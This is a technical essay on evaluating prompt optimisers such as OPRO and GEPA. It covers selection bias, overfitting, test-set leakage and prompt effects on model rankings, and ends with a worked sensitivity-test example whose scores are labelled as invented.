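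The GSM8K table also inflates scores by showing the instruction with the highest *test* accuracy for each pair of models. With 1,319 test questions, the inflation should be small. At 80% accuracy the standard error is 1.1 points, so the best of 20 equally good, independent instructions would score only about 2 points too high by chance. "Take a deep breath..." beat "Let's think step by step." by 8.4 points, so most of that difference must be real. But the gap between the best instructions from PaLM 2-L-IT (80.2%) and PaLM 2-L (79.9%) is too small to show that PaLM 2-L-IT is the better prompt writer.

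### Small question sets in 2026

Many recent studies use far smaller sets than OPRO's 261 questions. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three GPT-5.5 agents debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and an optimiser based on GEPA rewrites the agents' prompts. Two versions of the prompts each got 16 of the 24 development examples right. On 120 held-out examples, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, while the original prompts scored 53.3%.

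The two versions tied as much because the development set was too small to separate them as because of overfitting. Each of the 24 examples is worth about 4 points, and both versions beat the original by one example. The better version's gain is also less certain than it looks, because it was the best of seven alternatives. Correcting for that raises its p-value from 0.016 to 0.11, and repeated runs of the unchanged prompts differed by about 3.3 points. A second set of 120 examples gave a gain of 5 points, so the improvement is probably real, but nobody could have picked out this version from the development scores.

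Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how large a gain luck would produce in each of their own runs. They used GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of advice placed in the model's context. For each run, they took the question-by-question differences between the chosen candidate and the seed, shifted them so that the average was zero, and flipped signs at random to simulate candidates with no real advantage. They kept the best of as many simulated candidates as the optimiser had tried, and repeated this 20,000 times. These are the results with DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points on each optimiser's own measure:

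| Run | Candidates | Validation questions | Validation gain | Median gain from luck | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |

Two of the runs, SkillOpt and GEPA, had the same validation gain of 6 points. SkillOpt had tried 20 candidates on 50 questions, so luck alone would produce a gain of about that size. GEPA had tried only three candidates on 100 questions, and its gain was above the 95th percentile of the simulation. GEPA's gain was also the only one that mostly carried over to the test questions.

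A gain can pass this check and still not carry over to the test questions. When Giummarra and colleagues ran SkillOpt on HotpotQA with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, its F1 score on the selection questions rose from 62.0 to 77.6, but its test score fell by 3.2 points. They did not run the simulation for Qwen, but the 15.6-point gain would have easily passed the threshold from the DeepSeek run, where the 95th percentile was 9.1.

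Hu and Tang found that validation gains from GEPA and MIPROv2 can also be inflated. With 16 validation questions, the gains were overstated by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2, so scores from sets this small are barely usable.

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a case where optimisation apparently made a prompt much worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.4% on 50 hard arithmetic problems with the seed prompt, but 34.0% with prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 other problems. Both figures are averages over five runs. Singh attributes the loss to overfitting.

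Overfitting doesn't explain the figures very well. An overfitted prompt should do well on the questions that shaped it, but after the first round of one run, accuracy on the 30 tuning problems was only 36.7%. The seed prompt scored about 33% on the tuning problems and 62.4% on the test problems. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty or marking. The experiment used Singh's own version of GEPA, which caused no such loss on a set of logic puzzles, where the seed prompt and GEPA's both scored 79.2%. The result is weak evidence about GEPA, but it shows why a tester should always run the seed prompt on the test questions as well.

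### When the optimiser has read the questions

Optimisers that work from written criticism show the optimiser model far more of the questions, often with the right answers, than OPRO does. The model can then easily fit the prompt to those particular questions.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) measured how much tuning on the test questions could raise a score. The task was to decide whether statements count as hearsay under US law. With the test examples withheld, two rounds of optimisation by GPT-5 raised accuracy from 44 to 47 out of 64, or 73.4%. When the optimiser received the same test examples as feedback, accuracy rose to 61 out of 64, or 95.3%. This was a single diagnostic run with an early version of the paper's optimiser, but a difference of 14 answers is hard to dismiss. The score alone doesn't show whether the prompt contains the test cases or has rules that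 fit them unusually closely.

In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud kept the test examples out of the feedback and told the optimiser not to reuse the scenario of any example it had seen. They also searched the finished prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmarks. Sixteen of the 19 prompts contained none, and the matches in the other three were a stock mathematical phrase and an answer template. This search would miss a paraphrased example. Across the 17 runs that returned a rewritten prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation questions, which the optimiser could also read, and 5.2 on the test questions. The gap was much larger in some runs. One hearsay prompt raised GPT-4.1 Mini's validation accuracy from 76% to 96% but its test score only from 35 to 36 out of 49.

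Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found copied lessons in a prompt for a GPT-5.5 agent that works at a computer's command line. They ran GEPA on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the agent attempted each task twice per evaluation. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, with named lessons for individual tasks, and the success rate on the 12 tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they added ten new tasks, the agent with the optimised prompt succeeded on 54.5% of attempts across all 22, compared with 56.8% for the original agent.

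Over all 44 runs, the agent had one fewer success with GEPA's prompt than with the original. But that total includes the 12 tasks GEPA had tuned on, where its prompt did better. The percentages imply that on the ten new tasks, the agent succeeded in 7 of 20 runs with GEPA's prompt and 10 of 20 with the original. This gap is more worrying, although a difference of three runs could still be chance. Wang and colleagues work for a company that makes a competing optimiser, which did best in their comparison.

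A prompt can be full of copied answers without owing its score to them, as an experiment with a deep-research agent shows. The agent searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to rewrite the agent's two prompts. They tuned on 24 tasks, chose the best candidate on another 24 and tested it on 500, with no topic appearing in more than one set. The agent ran on GPT-5.4. Its score, from 0 to 1, depended mainly on how well the cited sources supported the report, and a wrong answer scored zero.

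The chosen prompts improved the score by 0.202 on the validation tasks and by 0.079 on the 500 test tasks. The test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.051 to 0.107. Two further runs gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the same test. GEPA had therefore found prompts that worked on unfamiliar topics, but reporting the validation result would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6.

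Nearly half of the winning prompts' text was an answer key, with training questions copied word for word beside their answers. The key probably doesn't explain the inflated validation gain, because the validation tasks covered different topics. When Lumer and colleagues ran the prompts on the 24 training questions, the gain was 0.090, almost the same as on the test. The agent had already answered 92% of those questions correctly with the seed prompt, so the key could add little, and several of the key's answers didn't match the dataset's. The hearsay task left much more room for improvement, since the model started with nearly a third of the cases wrong.

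Luck in selection better explains the gap of 0.12. Judging by the variation between test tasks, a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so the best of six equally good rewrites could appear to gain about 0.08 by chance. The seed prompt also happened to score 0.03 lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, which made any improvement look larger. The gap varied from 0.034 to 0.160 over the three runs, as one would expect if luck were the main cause.

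In another experiment, they replaced GEPA's detailed feedback on each aspect of a report with a single number, so that GEPA relied on scores alone, as OPRO does. Averaged over two runs, the prompts then gained 0.040 on validation but lost 0.021 on 120 test tasks. With detailed feedback, the prompts gained 0.118 on validation and 0.075 on test. Two runs are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the feedback may affect whether a search finds general advice or just a prompt that scored well by chance.

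### When the marking is at fault

Testing on new questions does not expose a prompt that exploits the marking program. The instruction to repeat the input word would have passed APE's rhyming test on any new word. The PrefPO experiments, in which optimisers directly targeted countable rules, found rewrites that gamed the rules in a similar way.

A real improvement in score can also come from how the answers are marked. GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek on MATH-500 raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 test problems. Giummarra and colleagues attribute this mainly to more answers being complete and in a form that the marking program could read. That is useful to anyone whose software has to read the answers, but it is weak evidence that the prompt improved the mathematics.

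The remedy is to mark some answers in a second way. Lumer and colleagues were concerned that their agent, optimiser and judges all came from OpenAI, so they marked 12 test tasks again with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was 0.129 with the new judge and 0.069 with the original ones. One of the researchers also labelled 48 citations by hand without seeing the judges' decisions. The judge of factual support agreed with the human label 80% of the time, and was too lenient in seven of its nine errors. These are small checks, but a prompt that merely exploited the original judges would probably not have shown a gain when Claude marked the answers.

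### Using separate questions

The standard protection against overfitting is to keep the optimisation, validation and test sets separate, and to run only the chosen prompt on the test set, once. Only the test score is suitable to report as the prompt's accuracy.

Melcer and colleagues tested the benefit of a validation set on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. When the program could choose from five rewrites of the prompt at each step, using a validation set clearly worked better than accepting every rewrite. When it could only accept or reject a single rewrite, there was no significant improvement. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from having more chances to find a good prompt, rather than from blocking bad ones. Those extra chances also inflate the winning prompt's validation score more.

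Splitting the questions also leaves fewer for tuning and fewer for scoring, which is a serious problem when there are few to begin with. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2021) examined this before automatic optimisers were common, when researchers were excited that models could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. Prompts chosen using only those few examples were barely better than prompts picked at random, and far worse than prompts chosen with extra held-out examples. A model that seems to learn from a few examples may therefore succeed partly because many others were used to choose its prompt.

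A random split can put questions from the same article into both the optimisation and test sets. To measure the effect, Lumer and colleagues wrote 96 new questions on their training topics. The gain was 0.112 on these questions and 0.079 on unseen topics. The inflation is modest, but splitting by topic takes no extra work if the questions already have topic labels. GSM8K has no such labels, so testers using it can do little more than remove near-duplicates.

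Yang and colleagues suggest stopping the optimiser early. Trying fewer instructions leaves fewer chances for a lucky high score, but the bias falls slowly. Stopping OPRO after 10 steps instead of 200 would cut the number of instructions from 1,600 to 80, and the bias in the independent case from 9.6 points to about 7. Using four times as many questions would halve the bias. Early stopping is still sensible when a run has made most of its progress, as the GSM8K run had by step 6.

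A larger set of questions reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't always help the search. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 system prompts on the competition problems of AIME 2024, using 128 answers per prompt to each problem. Different problems favoured different prompts, so the prompts' average scores became more alike as the researchers included more problems. They then optimised a prompt on just the two problems that best separated the candidates, and it improved results on other reasoning benchmarks. However, finding those two problems required many answers to all 30, and a score on two chosen problems doesn't measure general accuracy, so the final score still needs a large set.

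Hu and Tang recommend scoring both the starting and final instructions on questions that weren't used in selection. With 64 such questions, the reported gain was right on average, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, as is usual, reducing it to 3 points would take about 256 questions.

Testing on fresh questions corrects the reported score but doesn't improve the prompt itself. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including statistical tests and a second confirmation on separate questions. Over whole runs, none of these rules gave better final prompts than keeping the highest-scoring prompt. Drawing a new set of questions in every round didn't improve the final gain either, though they tried that in only one setting.

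### Limits on looking at the test set

A developer who sees a disappointing test score, changes the optimiser's settings and tries again has started to tune on the test questions, even if the optimiser never uses them. *Adaptive data analysis* is the study of this problem. In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed one solution, the *reusable holdout*, which is meant to keep a hidden test set valid even when each new query depends on the answers to earlier ones.

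Another is the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, gives the procedure:

```
best error = 1
for each new submission:
    measure its error on the hidden questions
    if error < best error − margin:
        best error = error
    report best error
```

A submission that doesn't improve on the previous score by the full margin gets that score back, so the submitter learns almost nothing about the hidden questions. A prompt optimiser could use the same rule for its validation set. With a margin of 3 points, for example, it would ignore smaller differences, which are mostly random and would otherwise influence the search.

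The mathematical guarantee is too weak to be much use at this scale. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove that the error of any reported score is at most of the order of

```
[log(k) / n]^(1/3)
```

for k submissions and n hidden questions. Leaving out the constant, this is 0.30 for OPRO's 1,600 instructions and 261 questions, or 30 points. Even with all 1,319 test questions it is 18 points. The guarantee covers the worst case, including people who deliberately attack the leaderboard, and ordinary use can be much safer. When Blum and Hardt analysed the submissions to a real competition on the website Kaggle, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder's results were very close to the ordinary leaderboard's.

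The Ladder also relies on the optimiser seeing only scores. It could work for OPRO if the hidden questions were separate from the samples in its meta-prompt. It wouldn't protect questions that TextGrad or GEPA used for feedback, because their critics receive the questions and the model's answers in full.

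## What prompt optimisation does to comparisons between models

A tester who compares several models on one shared prompt may pick a prompt that suits some models better than others. Tuning a separate prompt for each model avoids this problem, but the results then depend partly on how well the optimiser searched for each model's prompt.

Let a(M, p) be model M's accuracy with prompt p. If s is the shared prompt, and pA and pB are prompts tuned for models A and B, then

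```
a(A, pA) − a(B, pB) = [a(A, s) − a(B, s)]      lead with the shared prompt
                    + [gain of A − gain of B]  difference in tuning gains
```

The dispute is over the last term, which could reflect either ability that the shared prompt did not bring out in one model or a luckier or more extensive search.

### Six models under five kinds of prompt

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a suite of benchmarks from Stanford whose public leaderboards typically use one fixed prompt for every model. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) connected HELM to the DSPy toolkit to measure how much the leaderboards depend on that prompt. They ran six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical, with five kinds of prompt. The table gives average accuracy across all models and benchmarks.

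| Prompt | Contents | Average accuracy | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | A plain instruction | 60.5% | – |
| Zero-Shot Predict | The same instruction in DSPy's template | 61.4% | 138 |
| Zero-Shot CoT | The template plus a request for step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 164 |
| BFRS and MIPROv2 | Step-by-step reasoning, with worked examples or a new instruction found by search | 66.3% | 1,741 and 1,816 |

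BFRS tries random sets of worked examples. Like MIPROv2, it searched using only the training and validation questions, not the test questions. On average, the two optimisers improved scores by just 0.1 points over simply asking for reasoning.

When Aali and colleagues gave each model its best-performing prompt, rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. But they picked the best of five prompts by its test score, which favours lucky results. On GPQA, with 446 questions, the best of five equally good prompts would score about 2 points too high if each pair of prompts gave different results on a quarter of the questions. Every model gets a similar boost, so most of it cancels out when models are compared, but models with close scores can still swap places by chance.

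The top model changed on only two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations):

| Benchmark | Model | HELM baseline | Step-by-step prompt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini | 77.1% | 76.2% | 78.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 79.7% | 80.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini | 34.0% | 34.2% | 34.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.3% | 35.3% |

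Each score has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. The two models' intervals overlap in the last column, so Claude's leads are uncertain, but its 14-point rise on MedCalc-Bench is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

Claude also leads in the middle column, where both models have the same untuned prompt. A likely reason is that o3 Mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem without being asked. With the baseline prompt, the other models missed a step that o3 Mini took anyway, and a better shared prompt was enough to correct this.

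The six models ranked in the same order under all five kinds of prompt when their scores were averaged over the benchmarks, but the gaps between them changed. With the best prompts, o3 Mini's lead over Claude shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4. The best model for medical calculations might still depend on which kind of prompt is used.

Even a tester who rejects tuning has to choose a template. On GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B scored 40.4% with HELM's instruction and 55.8% with the same instruction in DSPy's template, which moved it from fifth place to third. Tuning can also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, Llama scored 68.5% with the step-by-step prompt but 56.5% with the prompt from MIPROv2, which had only 35 validation questions. A leaderboard that used MIPROv2 for every model would have put Llama last by 12 points.

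The step-by-step request also made models less sensitive to the rest of the prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, Aali and colleagues compared three prompts without the request and three with it. With the request, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 3.5 points to 1.0 for Qwen3 4B and from 1.0 to 0.2 for GPT-4o.

Aali and colleagues limited outputs to under 200 tokens, which may have distorted their results. In Han and Kim's HotpotQA experiment, a 200-token limit cut off many answers. Such truncation might help explain why Claude never scored above 84% on GSM8K, while the much smaller Qwen3 4B reached 91.9%.

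### Tuning before choosing a model

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) that a company choosing a model for an application should first tune a prompt for each candidate. The company will tune its prompt anyway, so scores from an untuned prompt describe a system it won't use.

The researchers, most of them at the software company SAP, tested five anonymised models from 2024 on three public datasets and five internal ones. TextGrad tuned the instructions for every dataset, with GPT-4o as the optimiser model. The researchers used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, to compare the models' rankings before and after tuning. Tau averaged 0.23, which means about 62% of pairs of models kept their order.

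The top model changed on five of the eight datasets, but each case has a complication:

| Dataset | Test questions | Top model before | Top model after | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | B, 85.0% | D, 93.0% | Some of D's gain came from answer format |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | C, 97.4% | B, 97.2% | Four of the five models started within 2.4 points of each other |
| MMLU | 833 | C, 86.0% | B | The table of tuned scores repeats the GSM8K figures exactly, apparently by mistake |
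| Database queries | 56 | C, 66.2% | E, 72.6% | Nearly all the test questions were also tuning questions |
| Product consultancy | 74 | C, 68.2% | E, 71.3% | GPT-4o was both the optimiser model and the judge |

A published example shows the GSM8K complication. Model D correctly calculated that 91 trees would be left, but ended with "Therefore, Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years". The marking program took the last number, 10, and counted the answer as wrong. The tuned prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end, which fixed the scoring error. Such corrections may account for much of the lead that Model D, with 8 billion parameters, has over a model with 123 billion.

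Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation runs, so we can't tell how much the rankings would have changed if they had tuned the same models again. The tau of 0.23 therefore overstates how much tuning changes the true order of the models.

The practical advice is still sound. On a task of extracting data from delivery notes, model B scored 24.6% with the original prompt, partly because it returned empty values. With the tuned prompt it scored 73.1% and moved from last place to second. A company that had rejected B on its first score would have rejected it for a fault that a new prompt could largely fix.

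The choice of optimiser can also decide the ranking, as a recent chess benchmark shows. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tuned prompts for eight models on 559 puzzles and tested them on another 559. They ran six optimisers three times each, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the optimiser model wherever the method needed one. These are the average test scores of three of the models:

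| Model | Untuned | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 27.0% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | 30.1% | Kept the original prompt |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.2% | 29.9% | 32.7% |

Flash Lite ranks last of the three models with GEPA but first with MIPROv2 or SIMBA. SIMBA is an optimiser that learns rules and examples from successful and failed attempts. With SIMBA, Flash Lite beats Muse by only about six puzzles, but it scores 7.6 points higher than with the untuned prompt, which is too large a gain to be luck.

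Two optimisers that only add worked examples, and use no separate optimiser model, raised Flash Lite's score by 6 to 7 points, so it can't have done well mainly because a model from the same family wrote its prompts. Flash Lite seems to benefit from examples, a benefit it did not get from GEPA's long instructions.

Prompts matter less when the models differ widely. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under three untuned prompts. Changing the prompt typically shifted a model's overall score by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Many models changed places in the middle of the table, where scores were close, but the top and bottom groups stayed the same.

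### Whether a tuned prompt helps other models

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, concluded that prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did not reliably help three other models. They tuned the prompts with their own version of GEPA for two tasks, proving algebra theorems in the computer-checked language Lean and answering GPQA questions. If tuning had found instructions that were simply better, the prompts would have helped the other models too.

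The paper does not state the number of test questions, but every score is a multiple of 1/36, so each task probably had 36. The table converts the percentages on that assumption.

| Task | Model | Handwritten step-by-step prompt | First GEPA prompt | Final GEPA prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 33 | 36 |
| Algebra | GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 18 | 22 |
| Algebra | GLM 5 | 35 | 33 | 34 |
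| Algebra | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 32 | 34 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| GPQA | GLM 5 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

The final prompt beat the handwritten one on DeepSeek and lost to it on Claude, but each difference was only one question. Compared with the first GEPA prompt, the final one did no worse on any model, and its largest gain was on GPT-5.4-mini, not DeepSeek. These differences are too small to show that the gains are specific to one model, and if anything they suggest some transfer between models.

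Larger experiments give better evidence that tuned prompts often fail to carry over to other models. In an appendix to *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues ran GEPA for 20 steps on each of 11 models, then tried every model's prompt on all the others. The models had to decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, and were tested on 400 questions. A prompt tuned for another model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points compared with the untuned prompt. Transfer could also be one-sided, with model A's prompt helping model B while B's prompt hurt A.

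The chess results are more favourable. Lesort and colleagues tested the best prompt from each of seven models on seven other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Flash Lite's prompt, which produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. A prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a weak player that can only choose from a list of legal moves, raised it on all seven. With that prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6%, compared with 16.3% for the best of its own optimisers.

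A prompt tuned on another model can beat one tuned on the target model if the search on the target model was poor. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports this for models that read images. Prompts that its new method tuned on three other models scored 71.5% to 73.1% on Qwen3.5-4B, while the prompt that TextGrad tuned directly on Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.3%. The new method did best when it tuned its prompt directly on that model, scoring 75.0%.

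Partial transfer is the commonest result elsewhere:

- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, but generally by less, and occasionally they hurt.
- In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which tuned sets of prompts to make creative writing more varied, prompts from two other models gave Qwen3-1.7B about two-thirds of the gain in variety that its own prompts did.
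- In *ConceptMix++* (2025), the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 did almost as well with prompts tuned for DALL·E 3 as with its own.

### Why one model's variants are a biased test of another

Optimised prompts transfer only partly between models, so a robustness comparison that uses prompt variants from one model's optimisation run is biased towards that model. The search kept those prompts because they scored well on that model.

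Suppose the kept prompts score 6 points above the average prompt on model A. If accuracy varies about as much between prompts on model B, and the two models' accuracies correlate at 0.3 across prompts, the same prompts should score only 1.8 points above average on B. The choice of prompts alone then gives A a 4.2-point advantage. Selection also narrows the spread of accuracy more for A than for B, even if both models are equally sensitive to wording, because it keeps many prompts that B handles badly.

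Chlenski and colleagues measured how differently models respond to one optimiser's prompts. They tested all 11 models with ten varied prompts from a GEPA run on GPT-4.1. For each question, they recorded how far a new prompt moved a model towards or away from each possible answer. On average, the shifts in one model explained only 9% of the variation in the shifts in another. The models agreed more on the answers themselves, at 39% on the same measure with the original prompt and 48% with the new ones.

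Using prompts tuned on a third model would remove the direct advantage of being the model they were tuned on, but a model that resembles the third one could still benefit. It is safer to use an equal number of prompts from optimisation runs on each model under test.

### Equal budgets and exchanged prompts

HELM uses simple, generic prompts because its designers, whom Aali and colleagues quote, wanted language models to work without "model-specific incantations". On this view, needing a special prompt is a weakness that should lower a model's benchmark score. A shared prompt also needs no tuning and lets anyone repeat the test.

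The opposing view is that a shared prompt isn't neutral either, as the o3 Mini and Llama results show. Both views have merit, and the better choice depends on whether ordinary users or a developer will write the prompts, as it does when choosing between mean and maximum scores.

Tuning prompts for only some of the models in a comparison is hard to defend. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this on a leaderboard for embedding models, where contributors can set their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed its rank. A developer could do this without intending to cheat, by submitting the prompt that had worked best.

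The obvious safeguard is an equal budget, which a benchmark could set as a number of test runs. Agrawal and colleagues already define the optimiser's task as getting the highest held-out performance within a fixed number of runs. But models given equal runs may not cost the same to test. In the chess study, a thousand calls with the untuned prompt cost $0.17 on Flash Lite and $1.92 on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the same money would buy about 11 times as many attempts on Flash Lite. Equal runs are better for comparing the models themselves, though equal spending makes sense for a buyer.

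Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good searches. Aali and colleagues gave every model the same number of trials, and Llama still ended up with a bad MMLU-Pro prompt. It would help to let each model keep the original prompt if tuning doesn't improve on it, use more than one optimiser, and repeat each run. Three runs of the COPRO optimiser on a chess task with Flash Lite had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, enough to change the order of models with close scores. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests choosing prompts by a lower confidence bound, which penalises uncertain scores, instead of by the average alone.

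Exchanging the tuned prompts shows how much of a lead depends on them. Take two models with these invented scores on held-out questions:

| Model | Prompt tuned for A | Prompt tuned for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| B | 74% | 83% | 78.5% |

Model A leads model B by 10 points on the prompt optimised for A and trails by 3 on the prompt optimised for B. When each model uses its own prompt, A leads by 1 point, so a developer who plans to tune the prompt could choose either. But A loses only 4 points when it switches to the other model's prompt, while B loses 9. A is therefore the safer choice if other people will later rewrite the prompt, although two prompts are far too few to establish how robust either model is.

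Testing every model on every tuned prompt adds little to the computation that tuning requires. Chlenski and colleagues' full table of 11 models and 11 tuned prompts needs 48,400 answers, less than an eighth of the number the scorer model produces in one default OPRO run on GSM8K.

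## A worked test that includes optimiser prompts

A sensitivity test can include optimiser prompts if their scores are kept separate from those of ordinary prompts. The following example and its scores are invented. A company wants to compare how well two models, A and B, sort customers' messages into four departments, and to find out how much the results depend on the wording of the instruction. It has 600 messages with known answers, and a program marks a response correct if it contains only the right department's name.

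### Building the list of prompts

The tester first splits the messages at random into an optimisation set of 150, a validation set of 150 and a held-out test set of 300. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation, but adds that the absolute size of a set usually matters more than its percentage. Here the test set gets half the messages because, at 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score is 2.3 points on 300 messages and 3.3 points on 150.

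The 40 prompt variants come from four sources:

- **People (9 prompts).** Employees each write one prompt from the same description of the task, without seeing anyone else's.
- **A paraphrasing model (9).** It rewords one plain instruction.
- **OPRO (18).** The tester runs it three times on each model, from different seed prompts, using only the optimisation set. Each run has 25 steps of eight candidates, which takes 30,000 answers from the scorer model. The tester then draws one prompt at random from steps 1–5, one from steps 6–15 and one from steps 16–25. Taking the best prompt from each part would bring back the bias towards high scores.
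- **A search for weak wordings (4).** A reversed search on each model looks for low scores on the optimisation set. The tester keeps the two finalists per model that score lowest on the validation set.

Reviewers who can't see the scores reject any prompt that changes the task. The tester replaces each rejected prompt with another from the same source and, for OPRO, from the same part of the run. Suppose 12 employees write prompts and three of them forget to name a department. Those three prompts don't belong in a measure of sensitivity to wording, but real users forget things too, so the tester should report how many prompts the reviewers rejected.

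One bad prompt variant can distort the overall result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested prompt variants on MMLU, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four of them. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance in the average score from 2.7% to 70%.

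Before opening the test set, the tester saves the final list and the planned analysis in a dated file, and uses the validation set to choose the best of the 40 prompts for each model. Choosing by test score would make the result look too good. *SPLICE* (2026), a paper on another prompt optimiser, gives an example from sorting film reviews into five grades. The chosen prompt beat the seed prompt by 5.9 points on the validation set (59.9 against 54.0), but by only 0.1 on the test set (56.3 against 56.2).

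### The scores, and what happens when they are pooled

The tester now runs all 40 prompts on both models, three times each, which produces 72,000 answers. The table gives each prompt's average test score as a percentage. Prompts are in the same order for both models, and semicolons separate OPRO runs.

| Source | Model | Scores | Mean | Spread | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | A | 70, 73, 74, 75, 76, 77, 78, 80, 81 | 76 | 11 | 70 |
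| People | B | 76, 75, 79, 78, 80, 78, 82, 81, 82 | 79 | 7 | 75 |
| Paraphrasing model | A | 74, 75, 77, 78, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81 | 78 | 7 | 74 |
| Paraphrasing model | B | 77, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 81, 82, 82 | 80 | 5 | 77 |
| OPRO run on A | A | 75, 80, 85; 88, 93, 95; 84, 91, 92 | 87 | 20 | 75 |
| OPRO run on A | B | 77, 80, 77; 78, 84, 84; 79, 80, 81 | 80 | 7 | 77 |
| OPRO run on B | A | 82, 86, 87; 78, 83, 85; 85, 89, 90 | 85 | 12 | 78 |
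| OPRO run on B | B | 80, 86, 89; 79, 83, 84; 81, 86, 88 | 84 | 10 | 79 |
| Weak-wording search | A | 55, 59, 70, 72 | 64 | 17 | 55 |
| Weak-wording search | B | 75, 73, 57, 59 | 66 | 18 | 57 |

Averaged over all 40 prompts, A scores 79.8% and B scores 79.3%, but B leads by 3 points on the prompts that people wrote. A leads overall only because 18 of the 40 prompts came from OPRO, and A gains more from those than B does. With six OPRO prompts instead of 18 and the same averages for each source, B would lead by 1 point.

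The pooled spreads, 40 points for A and 32 for B, are just as misleading. Each is the gap between the model's score on a prompt that a search kept because the model did badly on it and its score on a prompt from a search for high scores. On the prompts people wrote, the spreads are 11 points for A and 7 for B.

Separate results for each source of prompts help with different decisions. B is the better choice if employees will write their own instructions, but A may be better if the company will tune one prompt and keep it. Suppose the prompts chosen on the validation set are the last ones listed from each model's third OPRO run. The scores to report would then be 92% for A and 88% for B, rather than the highest test scores in the table, 95% and 89%.

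That 4-point lead is less certain than it looks. The *McNemar test* compares two sets of answers to the same questions by counting only the questions that exactly one set got right. If A alone is right on 24 messages and B alone on 12, the p-value is about 0.07. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, used this test on GPT-4o-mini, with 200 test questions for each of six benchmarks. An optimiser's prompts averaged about 74%, compared with 74.5% for plain instructions and 78.3% for the best method, which looked up similar examples. None of the gaps they tested between a benchmark's top two methods was statistically significant.

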